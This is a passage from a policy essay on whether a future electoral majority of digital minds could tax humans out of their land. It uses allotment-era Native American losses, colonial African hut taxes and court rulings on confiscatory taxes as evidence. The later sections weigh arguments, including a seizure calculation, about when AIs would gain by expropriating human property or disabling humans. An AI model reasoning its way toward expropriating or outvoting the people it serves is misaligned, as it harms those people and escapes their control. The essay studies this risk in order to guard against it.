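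Officials presented all this as a step towards equality. In a memo that McMillen quotes, an assistant attorney general warned that requiring consent would frustrate the policy of placing Native Americans on an equal footing with white people. A digital majority could make a similar argument against a tax exemption for biological humans, because equal treatment sounds fair to taxpayers who have never had an exemption.

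### How much of the land went to tax?

Native Americans owned 138 million acres in 1887 and had lost 86 million of them by 1934, according to a history in the online library Perlego. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* attributes 27 million acres of the loss to the laws that amended the 1887 act, including the Burke Act and a 1902 law that let heirs sell inherited plots still in trust. Most of the other 59 million or so acres were "surplus" land that the government bought or opened to settlers.

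The foundation does not divide the 27 million acres by cause. Doing so would be difficult, because an owner who sold land to pay a tax bill appears in the records as an ordinary seller. But the number of patents gives a rough idea of scale:

| Land | Million acres |
|---|---|
| Owned by Native Americans in 1887 | 138 |
| Lost by 1934 | 86 |
| Lost under the amending laws, by any route | 27 |
| Covered by fee patents issued from 1906 to 1920 | 4.2 |
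| Covered by forced patents, if they were of average size | 1.3 |

Even if every owner with a forced patent had lost the whole plot to tax, this would account for only about 5 per cent of the 27 million acres and 1.5 per cent of the total loss. These figures leave out people who applied for a patent and then could not pay the tax, and land that became taxable under separate laws in Oklahoma and on the White Earth reservation in Minnesota. The true share could be several times as high, but tax was clearly not the main cause of the total loss.

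People with full title also lost land for reasons other than tax. In 1908 the Indian Office found that 60 per cent of those with fee patents had already lost their land, although most had applied for the patents themselves. Two years is a short time for tax debts to build up, so many of these owners must have sold for other reasons or lost their land to fraud. At the Otoe agency in Oklahoma, the superintendent and a clerk helped a land dealer obtain patents for two dozen people, then charged them for the service and ran them into debt.

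Economists have mainly studied allotment's effects on where land changed hands, how people used it and how they lived. Leonard Carlson argued in 1981 that the government allotted reservations earliest where settlers most wanted the land. In a 2020 paper, Christian Dippel, Dustin Frye and Bryan Leonard used satellite data to compare plots within reservations. They found that people used land in full ownership more intensively than similar land still in trust, which is hard to sell or borrow against. Trust status therefore has an economic cost, but a family that has lost its plot does not benefit from the plot's higher output.

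Grant Miller, Jack Shane and Matthew Snipp estimated in 2024 that allotment and the assimilation policies that came with it raised various measures of Native American mortality by a fifth to a third. Their estimate covers all of these policies together, so it can't show how many deaths taxation caused.

### When a promised exemption is property

Some owners had a strong legal defence. When Congress divided the lands of the Choctaw and Chickasaw tribes, in what became Oklahoma, it promised each member 320 acres of average land, free of tax for up to 21 years as long as the first owner kept it. In 1908, a year after Oklahoma became a state, Congress lifted the limits on selling this land and declared it taxable. About 8,000 owners sued.

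In *Choate v. Trapp* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the owners. Oklahoma had argued that the tax exemption was a gift, which the government could take back. The court held that each member had given up a claim to the rest of the tribe's land in exchange for the exemption. The exemption was therefore property under the Fifth Amendment, and Congress could not remove it, just as it could not take ten acres of the land or the timber growing there.

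The court contrasted this with tax exemptions that states had offered to railway companies. Those were "a mere bounty", which a state could withdraw because it had received nothing in return. Courts normally interpret tax exemptions narrowly, but they interpret agreements with Native Americans generously and resolve doubts in Native Americans' favour.

If future courts followed this reasoning, biological humans who had given up something valuable for a tax exemption, such as a claim to public land, would have a much stronger case for keeping it than those who had received it as a favour. But although *Choate* protected owners from Oklahoma's taxes, it did not stop Congress from lifting the limits on sale, which left them exposed to land dealers. The exemption ended when the first owner sold.

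It also did little to restrain the Indian Office. In 1913 its assistant commissioner, Edgar Meritt, quoted *Choate* in a warning against forcing patents on people, but his superiors went ahead. On the Coeur d'Alene reservation in Idaho, Morris Antelope, Anasta Smo and Philip Wildshoe refused their patents and the tax. They pointed out that the original deeds promised 25 years without taxation. The superintendent replied that every Indian in the country could meet in council for a year without changing the law. In 1923 a federal appeals court sided with Antelope and Smo in *United States v. Benewah County*, holding that full title had never passed to them.

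The Indian Office then made this right very hard to use. McMillen reports that it treated anyone who had accepted a patent or mortgaged the land as having consented. Many had mortgaged their land only to pay the illegal tax, including a Blackfeet woman who borrowed $70. Congress passed laws in 1927 and 1931 to cancel forced patents, but only for people who still owned at least some of the land. About 470 patents were cancelled under these laws, fewer than 5 per cent of the estimated 10,000 that had been forced. By the mid-1930s some government lawyers had come to regard payments made under threat of a tax sale as compelled, but most of the land was already gone.

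### Buying land back in Minnesota

When owners in Minnesota fail to pay property tax for long enough, the state takes ownership of the land and the county manages it. Some of this tax-forfeited land lies inside reservations, but it did not necessarily come from Native American owners, because settlers and timber companies also forfeited land in northern Minnesota.

A Minnesota law that took effect in July 2025 gives tribal governments, which the state calls bands, the first chance to buy newly forfeited land that lies entirely within a reservation. Under Minnesota Statutes (2024), the county must notify the band, which has two weeks to make an offer, and must accept any offer that meets the appraised value. A band whose members lost land to an unlawful tax would therefore have to pay today's price for it.

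Earlier transfers depended on the county. Carlton County, which manages about 72,000 acres of tax-forfeited land, traded the Fond du Lac Band 3,200 acres inside the band's reservation for 1,500 acres in 2010. ICT reports that commissioners in neighbouring St. Louis County opposed selling the band two forfeited plots of 80 and 33 acres because the county would lose tax revenue. The band pays no property tax on land the federal government holds in trust. St. Louis County later dropped its opposition to the band's requests to put land into trust.

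Bands that buy land back must pay property tax on it until the federal government accepts it into trust. Minnesota tribes paid an estimated $7 million on such land in 2023, according to Tribal Business News.

The largest recent returns have involved other kinds of public land. The Bureau of Land Management's *Righting a Wrong* (2024) reports that a 2020 federal law restored about 11,760 acres of national forest to the Leech Lake Band. In May 2026 Minnesota's governor signed a law that allows the state university to return about 3,400 acres to the Fond du Lac Band, according to Buffalo's Fire's *Walz signs legislation allowing return of 3,400 acres to Fond du Lac* (2026). A bill introduced in the Minnesota Legislature (2024) would have given the White Earth Band state land in a forest on its reservation, but it excluded tax-forfeited land, which it left to a task force.

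### Taxes on huts and people

Colonial governments in Africa taxed people who often owned no land that officials could auction for unpaid tax. A hut tax was a yearly charge on each dwelling, and a poll tax was a charge on each person, usually each adult man. Even families that grew their own food and earned no money owed these taxes. To raise the cash, they had to sell crops or cattle, or send someone out to work for wages. If they didn't pay, officials could seize their animals or put the taxpayer to forced labour.

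The economist Mathew Forstater explained in 2005 why this succeeded in recruiting labour. People could have avoided an income tax by earning nothing, and farmers could have paid a tax in grain while farming as before. A tax on huts or heads, payable only in the colony's money, forced every household to sell labour or goods to people who had that money, who in settler colonies were mostly European employers and traders.

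Natal, now part of South Africa, taxed huts at 7 shillings a year from 1849 and 14 shillings from 1875. The Cape Colony's Glen Grey Act of 1894 pushed men to work away from home more directly, by charging those in one district 10 shillings a year unless they had spent three months working outside it. Cecil Rhodes, the colony's prime minister, called the tax a "gentle stimulant" to work. It was hard to collect, and the colony repealed it in 1905.

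Wage figures from the period vary, so the last column of this table is approximate.

| Colony | Yearly tax | Typical wage | Weeks of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1898 | 5 shillings per hut | 5–6 shillings a week in Freetown | 1 |
| Southern Rhodesia, 1904 | 20 shillings per man | 30–40 shillings a month in mines | 2–3 |
| Natal, 1906 | 20 shillings per man not liable for hut tax | 10–15 shillings a month on farms | 6–9 |
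| Kenya, 1922 | 12 shillings per hut | 8–14 shillings a month on farms | 4–7 |

A man with several wives often owed tax on several huts, so some households paid much more. The time needed to earn the tax also depended on where a man worked. A man from Natal could earn the 20 shillings in less than two weeks at the Transvaal gold mines, where pay was about 50 shillings a month, but he had to leave home to work there.

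### Did governments want workers or money?

Colonial officials sometimes said openly that they wanted taxes to bring in workers. The *East African Standard* reported in 1913 that Kenya's governor considered taxation the only way to make Africans leave their reserves to look for work. In 1903 settlers on Southern Rhodesia's legislative council voted for a tax of £2 per man, partly to increase the supply of labour, but the British government would approve only £1.

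Giovanni Arrighi's 1970 history of Southern Rhodesia suggests that the tax alone could not have made Africans depend on wages. At first they could pay it by selling grain and cattle to the mines and towns. Arrighi put these sales at about 70 per cent of Africans' cash income in 1903 and under 20 per cent by 1932. By then the government had moved many families away from good land near the markets and had helped white farmers to compete with them. Africans still needed cash to pay the tax, and the loss of land left wages as their main way to get it.

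Other historians give more weight to revenue. Britain expected each colony to pay for its own administration, and Leigh Gardner's *Taxing Colonial Africa* (2012) largely attributes tax policy to this requirement. Ewout Frankema and Marlous van Waijenburg found in 2014 that African colonies relied on hut and poll taxes mainly where customs duties brought in too little. The Gold Coast, which exported a great deal of cocoa, had no such taxes for most of the colonial period.

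This pattern does not rule out labour as a motive, since some colonies with little customs revenue also had settlers who wanted workers. The motives of raising revenue and obtaining labour could even merge. Van Waijenburg showed in 2018 that the unpaid work governments in French Africa demanded from their subjects was often worth more than any other item in early colonial budgets. The labour explanation seems strongest for Southern Rhodesia and Kenya, and the revenue explanation for Sierra Leone, which had hardly any European settlers looking for workers.

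### The revolts of 1898 and 1906

Sierra Leone's governor, Frederic Cardew, introduced the hut tax to pay for administering a protectorate that Britain had declared in 1896. Collection began in January 1898. Within weeks Bai Bureh, a ruler in the north, was fighting government troops, and a separate rising in the south killed hundreds of people, including traders and missionaries. The British hanged 96 people. Sir David Chalmers, whom the government sent to investigate, blamed the tax and recommended ending it. Cardew blamed other grievances, such as the chiefs' loss of their power and the slave trade. The colonial secretary sided with Cardew and kept the tax.

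In 1906, Africans in Natal took up arms against a new poll tax, most famously under a chief named Bambatha. Colonial troops killed between 3,000 and 4,000 Africans, while about two dozen white people died, and the tax remained in force after the revolt. The tax was not the only cause, because loss of land, high rents and cattle disease had already made many families desperate.

Africans outnumbered white people in Natal by roughly nine to one, but almost none of them could vote. The salt taxes in France and India ended when the people who paid them gained control of the law. The taxpayers in Natal and Sierra Leone were a majority but never gained that control. Biological humans could be in the same position if the law gave most of the votes to digital minds while humans were still a majority.

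### What the taxpayer has left to sell

In Africa's settler colonies, employers wanted African labour, so most taxpayers could earn the money they owed. A man who owed 20 shillings a year and earned 30 a month had to work about three weeks to pay the tax. This was a heavy burden and it broke up families, but he could pay it without giving up any land. In the United States, buyers wanted Native American land much more than Native American labour, so owners who couldn't find enough paid work had to give up land to pay the tax.

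The second case is closer to that of humans whose labour nobody will buy. Suppose a poll tax of $10,000 a year applies to two people who each own 100 acres. Each acre earns $300 a year in rent and would sell for $10,000, and both owners spend all their rent on living costs. One owner can earn $10,000 in ten weeks, so she pays the tax from her wages and keeps all 100 acres for life. The other can find no work and sells an acre in the first year to pay the tax. He then loses that acre's $300 in yearly rent, so he must sell slightly more land each year. Half of his land is gone after 31 years and all of it after 47.

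Demand from digital minds could rescue him. If rents and land prices rose tenfold while the tax and his living costs stayed the same, the rent would cover the tax many times over. He would be in danger again only if the tax or his living costs rose almost as fast as the rent.

The two cases also differ in who gains when a taxpayer is ruined. A colony that wanted workers or revenue lost them if its taxpayers starved or fled, so officials had some reason to keep the rate bearable. Someone who wants a taxpayer's land can gain from a rate that is too high to pay. Workers also had some bargaining power, because they could desert a bad employer or walk to a mine that paid more. A landowner who refuses to sell has much less bargaining power, because the buyer can wait for the tax sale.

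## Constitutional and human-rights limits on confiscatory taxes

An owner who faces a tax sale can still challenge the tax in court. Native American landowners won in *Choate v. Trapp* because the government had promised them a tax exemption in exchange for something valuable. Owners without such a promise must show that the tax violates a general rule of constitutional or human-rights law. They seldom succeed, and governments have often found ways around the rulings that owners won.

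### Why courts rarely treat a tax as a taking

When a government takes a particular house or field, most constitutions require it to pay compensation. It can't fully compensate people for a tax, because that would return all the revenue. Judges also tend to assume that voters can replace a legislature that taxes them too heavily, but biological humans couldn't do so on their own if most voters were digital minds.

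American courts are especially reluctant to intervene. In *Magnano Co. v. Hamilton* (1934), a company challenged a Washington state tax of 15 cents a pound on butter substitutes after the tax made it stop selling its margarine there. The Supreme Court upheld the tax. It said that destroying a business does not make a tax unconstitutional unless the tax is so arbitrary that it is really a confiscation.

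In *Moore v. United States* (2024), a couple who owned about 13 per cent of an Indian company challenged a $14,729 tax on their share of its undistributed profits, arguing that they had received no income. The Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to two because the company had received income, which Congress could attribute to its shareholders. The court expressly left open whether Congress may tax wealth or unrealised gains. The constitution requires Congress to divide any direct tax, including a tax on land, among the states by population. If two states have equal populations but one has ten times as much land value, the other's rate must be ten times as high. This makes a national land value tax impractical, but the rule doesn't apply to state taxes.

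A confiscatory tax is one so heavy that a court or constitution treats it as a taking of the property itself. Courts that do intervene use four main tests:

- **Ceiling:** do taxes take more than a certain share of the owner's income or of what the property yields?
- **Proportionality:** is the burden reasonable, given what the tax is for?
- **Equal treatment:** do people in similar positions pay similar amounts?
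- **Fair procedure:** does the owner get notice, an accurate assessment and a way to appeal?

### Ceilings in Germany, Argentina and France

In 1995, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's wealth tax was unequal because it valued land at 1964 prices and shares at current ones. The court added that wealth tax and income tax together should leave owners about half of what their property normally yields, a limit lawyers call the half-share principle, and that ordinary family homes should be exempt. Parliament never corrected the valuations, so Germany has not collected a wealth tax since 1997.

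Eleven years later the Federal Constitutional Court (2006) refused to extend the limit to a business owner who owed about 373,000 marks in income and trade tax, 60 per cent of a taxable income of 623,000 marks. It held that the constitution sets no general ceiling of 50 per cent and that the 1995 order concerned only wealth tax charged on top of income tax. It also said that high earners must still keep enough income to use as they wish. *Regulating government (’s share)*, a study of the rule's rise and fall, argues that the rule never had a convincing basis in the German constitution and was a political move by the court.

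*Constitutional Review of Tax Laws*, an article in the *German Law Journal*, suggests that a tax could violate property rights if owners had to pay it out of the property itself. Although the article says this hardly ever happens, it would happen every year under expropriation by taxation.

Argentina's Supreme Court has used a ceiling of 33 per cent since the 1940s. It struck down provincial land taxes that took more than a third of what the land could earn under good management, and applied the same limit to inheritance taxes. In *Candy* (2009), it ruled for a manufacturer that the law had barred from adjusting its accounts for inflation. Its nominal tax rate was 35 per cent, but the tax came to 62 per cent of its inflation-adjusted profit.

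France's Constitutional Council judges taxes against the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which requires them to reflect people's means. The Council's case file *Dossier documentaire, Décision n° 2018-755 QPC du 15 janvier 2019* (2019) quotes its rulings on wealth tax. In August 2012 the Council held that parliament could not restore the tax's old, higher rates without capping the total an owner pays as a share of income. Yet it accepted an uncapped levy on wealth for 2012, partly because the levy was a one-off. A one-off capital levy may therefore escape a limit that applies to an annual tax.

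In December 2012 France's Constitutional Council approved a top wealth tax rate of 1.5 per cent, with wealth and income taxes together capped at 75 per cent of the owner's income. It barred the government from including in that income any gains the owner had not yet received. It also struck down combined rates of 68.2 per cent on gains from stock options and 75.34 per cent on large company pensions, but left in place a rate of 64.5 per cent on other income from capital. The lawyer Daniel Gutmann concludes in CMS's *L’impôt confiscatoire au sens de la décision du Conseil constitutionnel n°2012-662 DC* that no single rate marks the point where a tax becomes confiscatory.

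These ceilings would give very different protection to a retired human with an income of $30,000 who lives on a plot that could earn $200,000 a year as a data-centre site.

| Ceiling | Most she could owe in a year |
|---|---|
| Argentina: a third of what the land could earn | $67,000 |
| Germany in 1995: half of the normal yield, if judges used the data-centre rent | $100,000 |
| France: 75% of the income she receives | $22,500 |

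Only the French cap keeps the bill below her income, but it leaves her $7,500 to live on and does not cover local property tax. The other two limits would protect her only if judges ignored what a digital buyer would pay for the land, or if the German exemption for homes covered a plot as valuable as hers.

### When a burden is out of proportion

Hungary dismissed a civil servant of thirty years and taxed the part of her severance pay above 3.5 million forints at 98 per cent. The tax took about 52 per cent of the whole payment, compared with a general income tax rate of 16 per cent. In *Case of N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Hungary had violated her right to property.

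The judges said the rate alone could not decide the case. They relied on the facts that the tax singled out a group who had done nothing wrong, reached the applicant when she was unemployed, gave her almost no time to prepare and allowed no assessment of her circumstances. Leijten (2013), a legal researcher, objected that later applicants could misuse some of the court's arguments. Three of the seven judges wrote separately that the ruling should not change states' wide freedom over taxes. A general tax on land that rose over twenty years would share few of the features that decided this case.

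In 1994, South Korea's Constitutional Court considered a 50 per cent tax on unusually large increases in the value of idle land, which owners had to pay even if they had not sold. The court accepted that a government may tax such gains, but objected that a flat rate of 50 per cent could take part of the owner's original capital and that the law gave no relief if prices later fell.

In 1999 the same court struck down a law that limited households in large cities to about 660 square metres of residential land. Owners paid an annual charge of 4 to 11 per cent of the value of any excess, with no time limit. The court reasoned that the charge would soon amount to confiscation without compensation. At 11 per cent, the payments add up to the full price of the excess land in just over nine years.

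A 2008 ruling on South Korea's tax on expensive homes dealt with the situation closest to that of retired humans. The court accepted rates of 1 to 3 per cent, but required relief for people who had long owned a single home and had little other income. In 2024 it upheld a later, heavier version of the tax.

### India's flat tax on land

In the 1950s the Indian state of Kerala taxed all land at 2 rupees an acre. One forest owner earned just 3,100 rupees a year because he could get official permission to fell trees in only a small area. Officials guessed that he had 25,000 acres and proposed to charge him 50,000 rupees, plus about 4,000 for land they had already surveyed, for a total of about 17 times his income.

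The Supreme Court struck down the tax by four votes to one. Writing for the majority in *Kunnathat Thathunni Moopil Nair vs The State Of Kerala And Another*, Chief Justice Sinha (1960) gave the example of landowners with equal areas, one of whom owned desert while another made large profits. Charging them the same amount was unequal because the law ignored what the land could earn. The law also failed on procedure because officials could send estimated bills year after year without completing a survey, and owners had no right to notice or appeal. The majority foresaw that the state would auction the forest for unpaid tax and might have to buy it itself.

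Justice Sarkar dissented. He thought that the tax was low, that area was a sensible basis for it, and that owners owed it for holding land, whether or not it was productive. The Supreme Court of India later upheld a tax of 50 rupees per hectare on tea and cardamom plantations, because the legislature had tried to equalise the burden between crops. The court contrasted this tax with the Kerala tax, under which owners of unproductive land were liable to be "eliminated by slow degrees".

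### How the tests would apply to humans

Unequal treatment may be the easiest fault to prove, because a court can compare two taxpayers without deciding how much tax is too much. France's Constitutional Council struck down a 75 per cent tax on incomes above €1 million on this ground. The tax, which would have affected only about 1,500 people (The Journal, 2012), applied to individuals instead of households. A couple who each earned €900,000 would have owed nothing, while a couple with one income of €1.8 million would have paid. The Council did not decide whether the rate was confiscatory. The government then charged employers instead, and the Council accepted that version a year later.

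A tax that explicitly targeted biological humans would probably fail the same test, as long as the constitution still protected them. If the government defended it as tagging, using biological status as a proxy for wealth, judges could ask why it did not tax wealth directly.

Courts would usually uphold a uniform tax, even if it took more from humans. In the United States, *Washington v. Davis* (1976) held that a law's unequal effects do not make it unconstitutional unless the government intended to discriminate. An energy tax that took a larger share of income from poor humans than from digital minds would survive unless challengers proved that legislators meant to harm humans. The European Court of Human Rights is more open to claims based on unequal effects. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), it accepted statistics showing that Roma children were far more likely to be sent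 to special schools, and required the government to justify the difference. But a government could justify a moderate energy tax by pointing to climate damage or its need for revenue.

Humans could argue from *Moopil Nair* that treating everyone alike is unfair when some need food and living space and others do not. This argument would work better against a flat charge per acre than against a land value tax, which already varies with the quality of the land.

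| Tax | Likely result | Humans' best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on biological humans alone | Probably fails | Equal treatment |
| Flat charge per acre | Could fail in India | It ignores what the land can earn |
| Uniform land value tax | Usually passes | Hardship to owners with little income |
| Uniform energy tax | Usually passes | Humans can't cut their use as far |
| One-off levy on all wealth | Often passes | Too little time to pay |
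| Secret rates, or no appeal | Probably fails | Fair procedure |

These are inferences from cases about human taxpayers, and no court has had to compare humans with digital minds. The last row describes Turkey's 1942 levy. Under *Tyler* and *Pung*, American owners also have the right to any surplus from a tax sale.

Taxes that are each acceptable can together take an unacceptable share of a person's income. Argentina's court has mostly applied its ceiling to one tax at a time. If taxes on land, energy and wealth each take 30 per cent of a person's income, each is below that ceiling, but together they leave the person with 10 per cent. In France, the Council considers the combined effect of taxes on income and wealth, so its approach would cover part of this burden but not the energy tax. Small yearly charges can also add up over time, and South Korea's 1999 ruling is unusual because the judges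 considered the effect over many years.

### How governments have overcome these rulings

Hungary's constitutional court annulled the 98 per cent tax on 26 October 2010. A bill to restore it appeared the same day, and parliament passed it three weeks later. Parliament also amended the constitution so that the court could review tax laws only on a few grounds, such as human dignity. The court relied on that ground to annul a rule that applied the tax to the previous five years. Three days later, parliament restored the tax for income received since the start of 2010.

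Kerala reacted almost as fast, with its governor issuing a new land tax ordinance two months after the *Moopil Nair* ruling, according to a later judgment on Indian Kanoon. India Code's *The Kerala Land Tax Act, 1961* (1961) kept the rate at 2 rupees an acre but let landholders apply for an exception. In the debate on the Parliament of India's *Constitution (Seventeenth Amendment) Bill* (1964), a minister proposed adding 44 state laws to the constitution's Ninth Schedule, which shields laws from challenges based on fundamental rights. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Ninth Schedule* lists Kerala's land tax law as number 38.

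A constitution that requires a two-thirds majority for amendments protects a group only if the group has more than a third of the votes. If humans were 1 per cent of voters, even a 99 per cent requirement would not let them block an amendment. Rules based on territory can protect a much smaller group. An amendment to the American constitution needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states can block it. The 13 smallest have about 4 per cent of the population. Humans who controlled those states could stop an amendment until enough digital minds registered there to outvote them.

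A majority that appoints the judges may be able to weaken these limits without a constitutional amendment. Germany's court abandoned any general half-share rule without the constitution's text changing. Judges also created most of France's limits. In a comment for the research institute OFCE, the economist Henri Sterdyniak argued that the Constitutional Council has to interpret the 1789 Declaration broadly because the Declaration no longer matches modern ideas of taxation. A later court could interpret it narrowly.

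Humans would also need a way to bring a case in time. The Hungarian civil servant waited 19 months for a ruling from Strasbourg, and Hanson's em era might be over by then. France has a faster route: 60 deputies or 60 senators can refer a law to the Council before it takes effect. Private Banker International reports that legislators challenged the 2013 budget on 20 December 2012, and the Council ruled nine days later. But 60 deputies are about a tenth of the National Assembly, and humans might hold fewer seats. Some American states make owners pay a disputed property tax before they can challenge it, which shuts out anyone who lacks the cash.

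### Exemptions, treaties and vetoes

A constitution could exempt one home per human from all property taxes and forbid amending that rule. Exempt plots of 500 square metres for each of today's 8 billion people would cover about 3 per cent of the Earth's land. The farmland that feeds them, at an average of 0.6 hectares per person, covers about a third, so digital minds would have far more reason to resist exempting it. The law would have to require humans to live on their plots, because otherwise digital firms would pay humans to hold land on the firms' behalf. The main drawback is that a permanent rule can't be corrected, even if humans later hold the best sites while digital minds live at subsistence.

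A contract or treaty can outlast a change in domestic law. In 1758 colonial New Jersey promised a group of Delaware Indians that it would never tax their new land. The Supreme Court enforced the promise in *New Jersey v. Wilson* (1812), even though the land had since been sold to other people. But the new owners then paid the tax for about sixty years without objecting, and in 1886 the Court held that this had given up the exemption. Humans who relied on a similar contract would have to contest every breach or risk losing its protection.

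A treaty has the advantage that an outside court can enforce it. Hungary's amendment did not bind the judges in Strasbourg, who awarded the civil servant €11,000 for her losses. But a state can leave a treaty, and if digital minds governed every state, humans might find no outside court willing to rule for them.

A veto would give humans the most direct control, since no tax on their homes could rise unless a majority of human voters or their representatives agreed. Cyprus's 1960 constitution included a similar veto. It required separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot representatives for any tax law, so eight of the 15 Turkish Cypriot members could block one, although their community was less than a fifth of the population. In 1961 they blocked an income tax, partly to make the government keep other promises. President Makarios proposed abolishing the veto in November 1963, and fighting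 between the communities broke out the next month.

The Cypriot veto was risky because it covered all taxes, so a small group could leave the state without revenue. A human veto limited to taxes on homes would give humans less bargaining power, but digital minds would have less reason to abolish it. If the previous year's rate continued whenever the two sides disagreed, the government would keep its existing revenue. But a tax based on market value would still rise with land prices, so humans would need a veto over increases in their tax bills as well as in the rate.

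## Would a digital majority choose to tax humans out of their property?

Humans would need a veto over their taxes only if digital minds wanted to raise those taxes a lot. No digital mind has ever voted on a tax, so the evidence consists of arguments about what digital voters would gain and the history of how human majorities have treated wealthy minorities.

### Could humans pay a tax on land or atoms?

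The most direct discussion is a short exchange on an internet forum. One commenter imagined AIs that shared Henry George's views, and didn't see how a human could pay land tax on a flat with room for several hundred server racks. The commenter added that the AIs might even tax atoms, since the carbon in a human body does nothing for their economy. Another commenter replied that humans could buy a broad share fund, which would grow with the economy, while land taxes would usually grow more slowly.

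A tax on the market value of the atoms in a person's body would be harmless. A 70-kilogram person contains about 13 kilograms of carbon, which would cost around $2 as coal. The tax could ruin people only if it were far higher than the market price of the atoms, and it would then be a poll tax on having a body.

The land tax is a more serious threat, and whether a share fund could cover it depends on growth rates. If a site is worth V, the yearly tax is t, the fund earns r and the site's value grows at g, the owner can pay the tax for ever out of a fund worth

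tV/(r − g).

The owner of a $200,000 site taxed at 1 per cent a year needs a fund of $100,000 to pay the tax indefinitely, if the fund returns 5 per cent a year and the site's value grows by 3 per cent. If the site's value grows by 4.5 per cent a year, the owner needs $400,000. If it grows as fast as the fund, no sum is enough. The legislature could also tax the fund.

The sceptic doubted that 8 trillion AIs who did all the work would let 8 billion useless humans live on their savings, when the AIs could vote for taxes that drove humans extinct. The other commenter answered that any group that did this would invite others to do the same to it. On this argument, secure property is an equilibrium that nobody gains by abandoning, as long as power may shift unpredictably and the parties either dislike risk or gain from investment and trade. The sceptic replied that everything depended on how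 much AIs disliked risk and gained from trade, which nobody had specified.

The defender of property rights also mentioned that Americans leave the Amish alone. The history of Amish taxes partly supports this. In 1961 federal tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who refused on religious grounds to pay social security tax. After a public outcry, Congress exempted self-employed Amish people in 1965. A tiny minority won a tax exemption from a majority that shared few of its customs. But the Amish gave up social security benefits in return, they support themselves by working, and they still pay property tax.

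### The fear of being next

*The case for AI property rights*, an essay by Guive Assadi last edited in January 2026, gives the fullest argument that humans would keep their property. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. His example is Alaska, where people and firms own about $1 trillion of property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take all of it and win any war that followed. Assadi argues that they don't mainly because everyone else would then fear being next, and people who fear losing their property stop working and investing. He expects AIs that own property to reason the same way about humans, even if humans produce nothing.

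A simple calculation shows how strong that fear would have to be. Suppose humans own a share *s* of all wealth and digital minds own the rest. Seizing the human share raises the chance that digital minds later lose everything by π. If they leave humans alone, digital minds have 1 − *s*. If they seize the property, they have 1 − π on average. They therefore gain whenever

π < s.

If humans own 60 per cent of wealth, digital minds gain by seizing it unless doing so raises their own risk of expropriation by at least 60 percentage points. If humans own 1 per cent, one added point is enough to deter them. On this argument, humans are in most danger when they have lost control of the law but are still rich, and they become safer as their share of the economy shrinks. A smaller added risk would deter digital minds that disliked risk or expected production to fall.

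To show that production would fall, Assadi cites War Communism, the policy under which Soviet Russia's government took over industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In episode 48 of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. The policy can't account for all of this, because a civil war was going on at the time. The policy also took property from the people who were producing things. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan forced landlords to give up most of their tenanted land around 1950, usually for much less than it was worth, but the tenants went on farming it and all three economies then grew quickly. Humans living on rent would be more like those landlords than like Russian factory owners or peasants.

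Filan made a similar objection, that AIs could distinguish between those who do useful work and those who don't, and take property only from the second group. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs will become obsolete too, and will then be in the same position as humans. A rule that only workers may own property is therefore bad for anyone who expects to stop working.

Filan then asked what would happen if AIs so advanced that they never become obsolete did 60 per cent of the work and weaker AIs did the other 40. Assadi thought the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans lose everything. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could take the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves there, whereas Americans who conquered Alaska could not copy themselves onto the land. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy their hardware first, and that some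 jobs may always suit small, cheap systems. Both agreed that it is unclear how easy the hardware would be to destroy.

These replies are reasonable, but they assume that AIs would treat what happens to humans as a warning about their own property. That is plausible for a sudden confiscation, but much less plausible for a tax that rises from 1 to 2 per cent. Assadi himself describes property in the Nordic countries as extremely secure, and taxes there are among the highest in the world. Digital minds could therefore raise taxes substantially without making each other fear for their property. Their main reason to object would be that they had to pay the tax too.

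### Jefferson's plan for other people's land

Assadi's argument concerns total expropriation. When Filan asked whether taking part of a group's property could be rational, Assadi agreed that it could and gave Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans as an example.

Jefferson thought tribes needed large territories because their ways of hunting or farming used a lot of land. If they adopted the settlers' methods, they might need only about a tenth of it and could trade the rest for ploughs and training. Assadi called this a semi-coerced sale that was economically rational but not just. By contrast, he thinks Andrew Jackson's later removal of the Cherokees was a mistake even from the government's point of view, because other tribes then had no reason to trust its treaties and fought harder.

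Jefferson had a way of obtaining the land that was closer to taxation than Assadi's summary suggests. In 1803 he wrote to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run into debt at government trading posts. He expected that once they owed more than they could pay, they would be willing to give up land.

A digital majority could reason as Jefferson did. Humans would need some land for homes and food, but they would hold much more that they used only lightly. A land value tax would make them sell whatever they could not afford to keep, without any official having to negotiate a treaty. If the tax stopped at that point, humans might live as well as before on a tenth of the land, but the same legislature would set the rate again the following year and could raise it.

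Assadi does not claim that human property would be safe from this. He expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more and invest what they earn. He also expects some people to have their property seized in future wars and revolutions. He puts the risk of extinction or something as bad at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Neither figure includes the risk of heavy taxes on survivors.

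### Trade protects what an owner can withhold

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, base their case for AI rights on trade. They argue that under current law humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma: each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. AIs own nothing and cannot enforce a promise, so they have little to lose by attacking. In episode 44 of *AXRP* (2025), Salib proposed giving them the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people. Both sides could then expect to gain from trade year after year, and an attack would end those gains.

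According to Assadi, this proposal assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour. They might, even if they were better at every task. A lawyer who types faster than any typist still hires one, because an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. But the lawyer can't create another lawyer for less than a typist's wages, whereas running one more AI might cost less than feeding a human. If it does, no employer will offer a wage that a human can live on.

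Humans could still trade by renting out their land, and the gains from that trade would give a digital majority a reason not to kill them. But the majority would have hardly any reason not to tax them, because the land remains when the rent is taxed away. Workers can stop working if their wages are taxed away, so selling labour protects people more than renting out land does. Suppose a digital firm pays $8,000 a year for a plot that is worth $10,000 a year to it. The firm would lose $2,000 a year if the owner refused to rent. If the government instead taxes the owner $8,000, the firm can keep using the plot and the public receives the rent.

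### What the median voter wants

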